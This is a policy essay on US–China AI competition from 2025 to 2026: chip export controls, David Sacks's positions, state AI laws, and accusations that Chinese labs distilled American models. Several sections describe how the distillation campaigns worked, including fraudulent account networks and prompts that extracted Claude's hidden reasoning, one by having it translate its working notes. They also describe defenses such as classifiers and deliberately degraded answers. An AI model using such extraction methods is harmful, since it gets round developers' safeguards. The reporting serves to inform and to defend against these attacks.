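Amodei agreed with Sacks that China was a serious competitor and that losing would be a disaster. He concluded that the United States should tighten export controls. He argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and he thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips, while China would have them only if the United States let it buy them, because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion. He didn't think more efficient training weakened this argument, since it made every chip more valuable.

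Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (January 29, 2025) took the opposite view. It argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with less, and that they cost American companies sales. Amodei doubted that scarcity had been the main cause. He guessed that DeepSeek's stock of chips was within a factor of two or three of that of the major American companies.

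Scarcity may have helped DeepSeek anyway, but American companies could use its published techniques on far more chips, so the controls would still leave the United States ahead. Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, though he denied that they were a way to "duck the competition". Whatever his motives, his argument depends on his belief that the decisive systems would need millions of chips.

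### The January order and the Action Plan

The administration began with deregulation. *Executive Order 14179*, which Trump signed on January 23, 2025, directed three officials, including Sacks, to review all agency actions taken under the Biden order. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that hindered American dominance. The order calls certain existing policies "barriers to American AI innovation" but doesn't describe any of them.

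The government was still looking for the barriers six months later, when one of the first recommendations in its July Action Plan was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hindered AI. The plan also called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, and for agencies to consider withholding AI funding from states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. It recommended removing references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk.

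The plan was much more specific about construction. It proposed exempting many data center projects from full environmental review, opening federal land to them and their power plants, keeping existing power stations running and connecting new ones to the grid sooner. It noted that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had rapidly expanded its grid.

The case for building data centers faster is the strongest part of Sacks's program. A company can write a report while it trains a model, but it has to wait for a data center to get a permit and electricity, and that wait can easily last longer than the US lead over China. Amodei's view that chips decide the race also supports building, and one could accept this whole argument while keeping the 2023 reporting rules.

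### The June interview with Maria Bartiromo

Sacks appeared on Fox Business's "Mornings with Maria" on June 20, a month before the plan came out. He called the competition "fierce" and warned against complacency, much as he had in January, but this time he talked mostly about chips. He said Nvidia was "one-and-a-half or two years ahead" of Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker. He saw good arguments for not selling China the most advanced chips, saying "I think restricting China makes sense." But he wanted American companies to win every other market, and thought America would regret restricting sales there.

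In January, when Fox asked about restricting technology ties with China, Sacks had said only that it was possible. Since then, the administration had tightened some export controls and loosened others. According to the law firm Steptoe, it imposed a new license requirement that spring on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules on sales to China. In May, the administration rescinded the "diffusion rule", a Biden-era framework for worldwide AI chip exports.

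Sacks had also changed what he meant by winning. On Fox in January he measured the race by how many months Chinese models were behind. By June he was also talking about market share, and told the Amazon conference that if Huawei had 80% of the world market in five years, "that means we lost". The two measures can conflict, because selling an Nvidia chip to a Chinese AI company increases America's share of the chip market but also helps that company catch up. Sacks could mostly avoid this problem as long as he wanted to sell mainly to the rest of the world.

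### Selling chips to China

In mid-July, the administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China. Sacks defended the decision on July 15, calling the H20 a "deprecated chip", according to *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025). He said the US still shouldn't sell China its best chips, but that selling it older ones would take business from Huawei. Republican Senator John Kennedy told Semafor, "I think it's a mistake."

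Sacks later gave Hewitt the full reasoning. China is the world's second-largest market for chips, and if Huawei were the only supplier there, it could use the revenue to expand and then export cheaply everywhere. China also has several hundred thousand AI developers, who would rather use CUDA, Nvidia's software. Without Nvidia chips, they would write their programs for Huawei chips.

Whether this works depends on what Chinese companies would do without the Nvidia chips. If they could buy as many equally good chips from Huawei, a sale takes revenue from Huawei and gives China little it couldn't get anyway. But if Huawei can't make enough good chips, each Nvidia chip adds to what China can train and run. Sacks estimated in June that Nvidia was up to two years ahead, which supports the critics, because even Nvidia's older chips could then be better than anything Huawei sold. Amodei also doubted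 that Huawei could keep up with demand, and he had wanted the H20 banned since January.

People who favored a harder line on China began to ask whether Sacks was tough enough. "I consider myself to be a China hawk," he replied on October 6, in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). According to the Taiwanese financial site Anue, he argued that the Biden administration had also allowed Nvidia to sell AI chips to China, and that nobody had minded until Trump agreed to it. He also said that Biden's export rules had driven Middle Eastern countries toward China.

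He had a point about the H20, which Nvidia could sell to China throughout Biden's last year. But the comparison no longer held after December 8, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a 25% cut for the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the H200 Nvidia's second-best AI chip. It does between six and seven times as many calculations per second as the H20. It is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The United States had barred China from buying the H100 since its release. Sacks told Hewitt that both administrations had let China buy "lagging" chips but not leading ones. But the Biden administration had tightened its limits in 2023 to stop sales of the H800, a weaker version of the H100.

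Beijing had already told its technology companies in September to stop buying Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). "They're rejecting our chips," Sacks said on December 12, as Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported, and he sounded unsure whether the US strategy would work. He thought China's leaders had understood the strategy and wanted to protect Huawei. That is a reasonable interpretation, and the refusal suggests that Beijing saw dependence on Nvidia as a danger. But the policy achieves nothing if China won't buy, because Huawei keeps its market, and the critics' objection applies in full if China does buy.

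Sacks's argument is also hard to reconcile with the administration's chip policy. In the same week that Trump approved H200 sales to China, Sacks was arguing that state AI laws would let China "race ahead". Lee (2025) concluded in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, a Bloomberg opinion column, that the White House used China as a "bogeyman" until technology companies wanted to sell to it. Sacks's theory about Huawei is a real answer to this, and one can hold it sincerely. But someone who thinks the US lead is too short to spend a few hundred hours on paperwork should be very worried about selling China fast chips.

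### State laws and safety reports

With the federal order gone, Sacks worried most about state rules. At the Amazon conference he counted 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and blamed a "doomer cult". Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it from Trump's tax and spending bill in July, as Construction Dive reported. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order on state AI regulation instead.

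Sacks told Hewitt that the order couldn't override state law by itself. It called for a national law from Congress and set up a Justice Department team to sue over the "most onerous" state rules, on grounds of free speech or interstate commerce. It left alone state laws on child safety and local decisions about whether to allow data centers.

His main example was California's S.B. 53, which requires AI developers to report on safety. He called it "burdensome in and of itself, and now multiplied by 50", with different definitions and deadlines in each state. The worry about 50 sets of rules is fair, but S.B. 53 is a poor example of a law that traps start-ups. It covers only developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold as in the Biden order, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. The natural remedy for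 differing state reports is a single federal report, but the administration had abolished the one that existed.

Abolishing the duty to report also reduced safety, because the government now depends on what companies choose to tell it. The Commerce Department had wanted test results so that the government would learn early if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. It had promised to keep the reports confidential.

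When Hewitt raised the fear of catastrophe, Sacks said he was "personally not that worried". He argued that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, was mainly a consumer technology. He said the idea of machines destroying civilization was "pretty much in the realm of science fiction", because a chatbot was like a better web search and had no goals of its own.

This addresses a different worry from the one behind most of the reports. Someone who wants to make a weapon supplies the goal, so the model only has to be useful. This kind of misuse is harder to prevent when everyone can have a powerful model on their phone. Sacks recommended that people try the models themselves, but the reports also covered models still in training, which the public couldn't use.

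The administration's own plan gave the danger more weight than Sacks did. It warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It told the Commerce Department's AI center to test them "in partnership with frontier AI developers", which left the companies free to decline. In June 2026 Trump signed a further order to expand voluntary oversight of advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks in that order resemble those in the Biden order Trump had revoked.

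## Distillation and the lead over China in 2026

In January 2025 Sacks accused DeepSeek of copying from OpenAI. By September 2026 the US government had named six Chinese companies and four families of American models in similar accusations. The accusers had also begun to publish numbers, which OpenAI hadn't done in 2025. The new evidence covers what Chinese companies did after R1 much more than how DeepSeek built R1.

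### Accounts and exchanges

OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China on February 12, 2026. It accused the company of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and reported "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defenses, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). The News quoted the most specific charges, which were that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that employees had written code to collect the answers automatically.

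Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Lawfare noted that Google also reported an attack that month, with 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Anthropic matched accounts to companies by IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. The prompts often looked harmless. One typical prompt was an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and it stood out only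 because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic made the largest accusation, against Alibaba, in a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren described by The Standard. It raised its figures sharply in September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

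| Company accused | Anthropic's charge | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | part of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | part of about 24,000 |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | part of about 24,000 |
| Alibaba (April 22 to June 5) | June 2026 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba (May to July) | September 2026 | over 151 million | more than 3,500 |

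The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals can't be added. At its peak, the later campaign ran at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is up to about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, a pace no human customer keeps up.

Anthropic did not publish the metadata behind its conclusions, and it competes with all the companies it accused. But its account removes one weakness of the 2025 evidence. That evidence may all have come from a few observations at Microsoft and OpenAI, whereas Anthropic observed different traffic on its own systems.

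### What DeepSeek asked Claude for

DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in February, but even that small share could be useful. DeepSeek had needed only about 800,000 samples to teach six small models to reason, and 150,000 well-chosen answers could noticeably improve a model in a few subjects, though they could not have been enough on their own to build R1.

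The content of DeepSeek's requests is more revealing than their volume. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write that out step by step. This partly gets around a developer's decision to hide its model's reasoning. But a model that already has the answer will probably reason straight to it, without the abandoned attempts that make real reasoning useful to a student model.

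Other prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric. The student model writes the answers and Claude's grades serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, so the student can learn from Claude's judgment without training on its text. OpenAI had told the House committee in 2025 that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models in much the same way. DeepSeek's published denials don't cover this practice. DeepSeek also had Claude write censorship-safe replies to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

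### The advisory of September 8

In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, also accused China of industrial-scale distillation. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he wrote that such campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a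 supplement".

The agencies listed 12 American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of them came out too late to train the original versions, which were both released by January 20, 2025. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small variant listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available before R1. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed at the end of September, well after the period the agencies gave.

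Read charitably, the agencies may have meant the whole series, since DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025. But then most of the list has no bearing on the model Sacks was talking about. The list also leaves out o1, the model whose reasoning R1 was supposed to have copied. The skills the agencies say DeepSeek took include legal work, creative writing, question answering and tool use, but not mathematics. All of this fits the view that American models helped DeepSeek more with everyday requests than with the reasoning that had alarmed investors.

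The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. But buying the data would not have changed the figure much, since even 10 billion tokens at o1's list price would have cost $600,000. The main expense was developing the teacher model, which OpenAI had already paid for.

### China's replies

China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to self-reliance but said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

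China's commerce ministry made the better argument. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). That is true, and the US agencies agree that the technique is legitimate, but it doesn't answer the charge about fake accounts and disguised traffic. The ministry also promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

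The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. It also noted that the agencies alleged government awareness, not direction, and qualified even that claim.

### How much of China's progress it explains

In November Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and government documents. AsiaOne carried it in full as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Much of the activity was public. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and building 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's models. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

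So Chinese researchers distilled o1 before R1 existed, even though o1's reasoning was hidden. That makes Sacks's suspicion more plausible in general, but it isn't evidence about DeepSeek, which had no part in that paper.

Reuters reported that a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

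The agencies inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' work. The scale is good evidence that the companies valued the data, since 151 million exchanges is nearly 190 times the number of samples that DeepSeek used for its small models. But it doesn't show what the models would have been like without distillation, and R1-Zero had already shown that at least one big step did not need a teacher. Still, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which suggests that distillation was more than a minor convenience for the company.

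The importance of distillation probably differs by company and by skill. If it is the main cause, Chinese models should be closest to American ones in the skills that the campaigns targeted, such as coding and tool use, and should fall further behind when access to American models gets harder. Nobody has published a test of this, so the public evidence can't support or exclude the claim that distillation is the main reason.

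### Whether the defenses worked

As Sacks had predicted, American companies acted against distillation, which he expected to slow the copying. Anthropic built classifiers to recognize distillation traffic, tightened checks on the kinds of accounts that fraudsters exploited most, and shared its findings with other laboratories and cloud providers. It also began working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

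There is little sign that the copying slowed. Anthropic's reported total rose from 16 million exchanges in February to almost 200 million in September, according to Dmytro Syzov's (2026) Ukrainian article on the company's report. Better detection would also raise the count, so the twelvefold increase overstates the growth. But Anthropic described the methods as increasingly sophisticated. In one case, an attacker told the model to act as a translator and put its earlier working notes into Japanese, which exposed reasoning that Anthropic normally shows only in summary.

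The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds that the campaigns used both fake accounts and exchanges harvested from users. The harvesting is hard to stop because the questions come from real people with ordinary purposes.

The US agencies recommended a harsher defense, in which companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A model trained on those answers learns their errors, and its developer may not notice for months. The Next Web objected that innocent customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. That is a serious problem for a product that people use for medical or legal questions, and the more closely distillers imitate ordinary customers, the more often it will happen.

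### Kimi K3 and Sacks's second position

In July 2026 the dispute moved to Moonshot's Kimi K3, a powerful model that was gaining users in the United States. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had targeted Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, with large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

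The charge looks somewhat stronger now. The September advisory repeats it, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one illicit distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. But neither document shows how much of K3's capability came from Claude, and a model can be built with both copied data and original engineering.

Sacks, who had left the AI czar post in March, sided with the skeptics on policy. He opposed treating Chinese open-weight models as tainted because of unproven allegations, arguing that this would harm American open-source developers, many of whom build products on published weights regardless of their country of origin. A rule barring models trained on improperly distilled data could also cover American products built on those models, and the makers of those products would have no way to check how the original developer got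 its data.

His two positions are consistent, because one can believe that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models and also think that banning the resulting models would do more harm than good. In January 2025 he had said only that theft was "possible", and had predicted that the companies themselves would take countermeasures.

His standard of proof is harder to defend. He told Fox there was "substantial evidence" against DeepSeek when nobody had published any. By July 2026 Anthropic had published counts, methods and an explanation of its attributions, though not for K3. Sacks then stressed that the allegations were unproven. Perhaps he had seen private evidence in 2025 and found the case against Moonshot weaker. Otherwise, he was asking for more proof when the accusation threatened something he wanted to protect.

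Supporters of restrictions emphasize the risks of doing nothing. Anthropic argues that distillation lets a competitor quickly and cheaply acquire capabilities that took another laboratory years to develop. It also argues that the copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the original to make biological weapons or attack computer systems. Once a developer publishes the weights, no government can recall them. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) presents distillation as a way around American chip controls, and Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Fortune* that those controls don't cover it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* favors penalizing the companies that do it.

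The argument about safeguards is the strongest, although it applies to any powerful open-weight model, distilled or not. Moonshot has since shown that a developer can reduce the danger somewhat. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot cut the score of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% by removing cyberattack material from its training. K3 had scored 33%, so its successor was still far more dangerous.

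Anthropic's argument that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls is less convincing. The company reasons that copying at scale also takes advanced chips, but DeepSeek spent only about $10,000 on computing to generate the data for its small models. Chip controls hardly limit the copying, though they do limit how much reinforcement learning a Chinese company can add afterward.

### Measuring the lead

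Sacks discussed the race with Maria Bartiromo again at Davos in January 2026. An estimate from June 2026 put the American lead at six to nine months, longer than the three to six months Sacks had given Fox. K3's release in July made the lead look short again. The estimates depend heavily on how one measures the lead, so these changes don't necessarily mean that China fell back and then surged.

The usual method is to find the date when an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does today. If the Chinese model is $\Delta S$ points behind on some test, and the American leaders have been gaining $r$ points a month, the lead in months is roughly

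$$L \approx \frac{\Delta S}{r}$$

A six-point gap is a six-month lead when the leaders gain one point a month, and a three-month lead when they gain two. So the lead measured in months can shrink while the gap in ability stays the same, because everyone is improving faster. The lead also changes abruptly when a Chinese company releases a new model. It is longest just before the release and may have halved a week later.

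The size of the lead also depends on which models are counted. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on December 3, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). A comparison limited to open-weight models leaves out Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched in November without publishing the weights. Alibaba says it rivals the best American models. The leading American laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released. Counting those would lengthen the lead, as counting o3 would have done in January 2025.

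Distillation may distort benchmark results. If a company trains a model on millions of Claude's answers to programming problems, the model will improve most at programming, which many benchmarks also measure. The model could then look three months behind on a benchmark but be further behind on tasks for which the company didn't collect answers.

The US lead over China is much longer in computing capacity than in models. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that the Horinger site, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the biggest sites grew fourfold each year, China would need nearly two years to close that roughly 14-fold gap. Better algorithms or distillation can make up for some of the difference in capacity. A US lead of some months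 in models and perhaps two years in computing is what one would expect if Chinese companies were getting more out of each chip, whether by ingenuity or by copying.

### Audits and the November proposals

By the fall of 2026 the administration had moved partway back toward oversight. On September 29 Trump signed a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start before they know exactly which standards to apply.

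An outside audit probably takes more of a company's time than the reports under the 2023 Biden order would have, but the companies agreed to it and can presumably stop. Sacks had objected to the order as a burden in a close race, and he still considered the race close.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted such commitments to be legally binding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were seeking rules that would protect them from competitors.

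Anthropic has an interest in the rule. It can afford evaluators and lawyers, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote. Sacks had made a similar point about big technology companies and start-ups in 2025. But a rule can benefit Anthropic and still be good. Even if the charge of capture is true, it may still be dangerous to let a new model build its successor without a delay.

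The better objection is the one Sacks made in 2025, that America can't spare the time. A wait of two or three months would use up between a fifth and a half of a lead of six to nine months, if Chinese companies kept going at full speed. Whether they could depends on which side is right in the disagreement that Reuters described. If distillation is the main reason they have kept up, slower American releases would slow them as well, since they would have to wait for better American models to distill. If their own engineering matters more, they would keep closing the gap, and the delay would reduce the American lead by about as much as Sacks fears.
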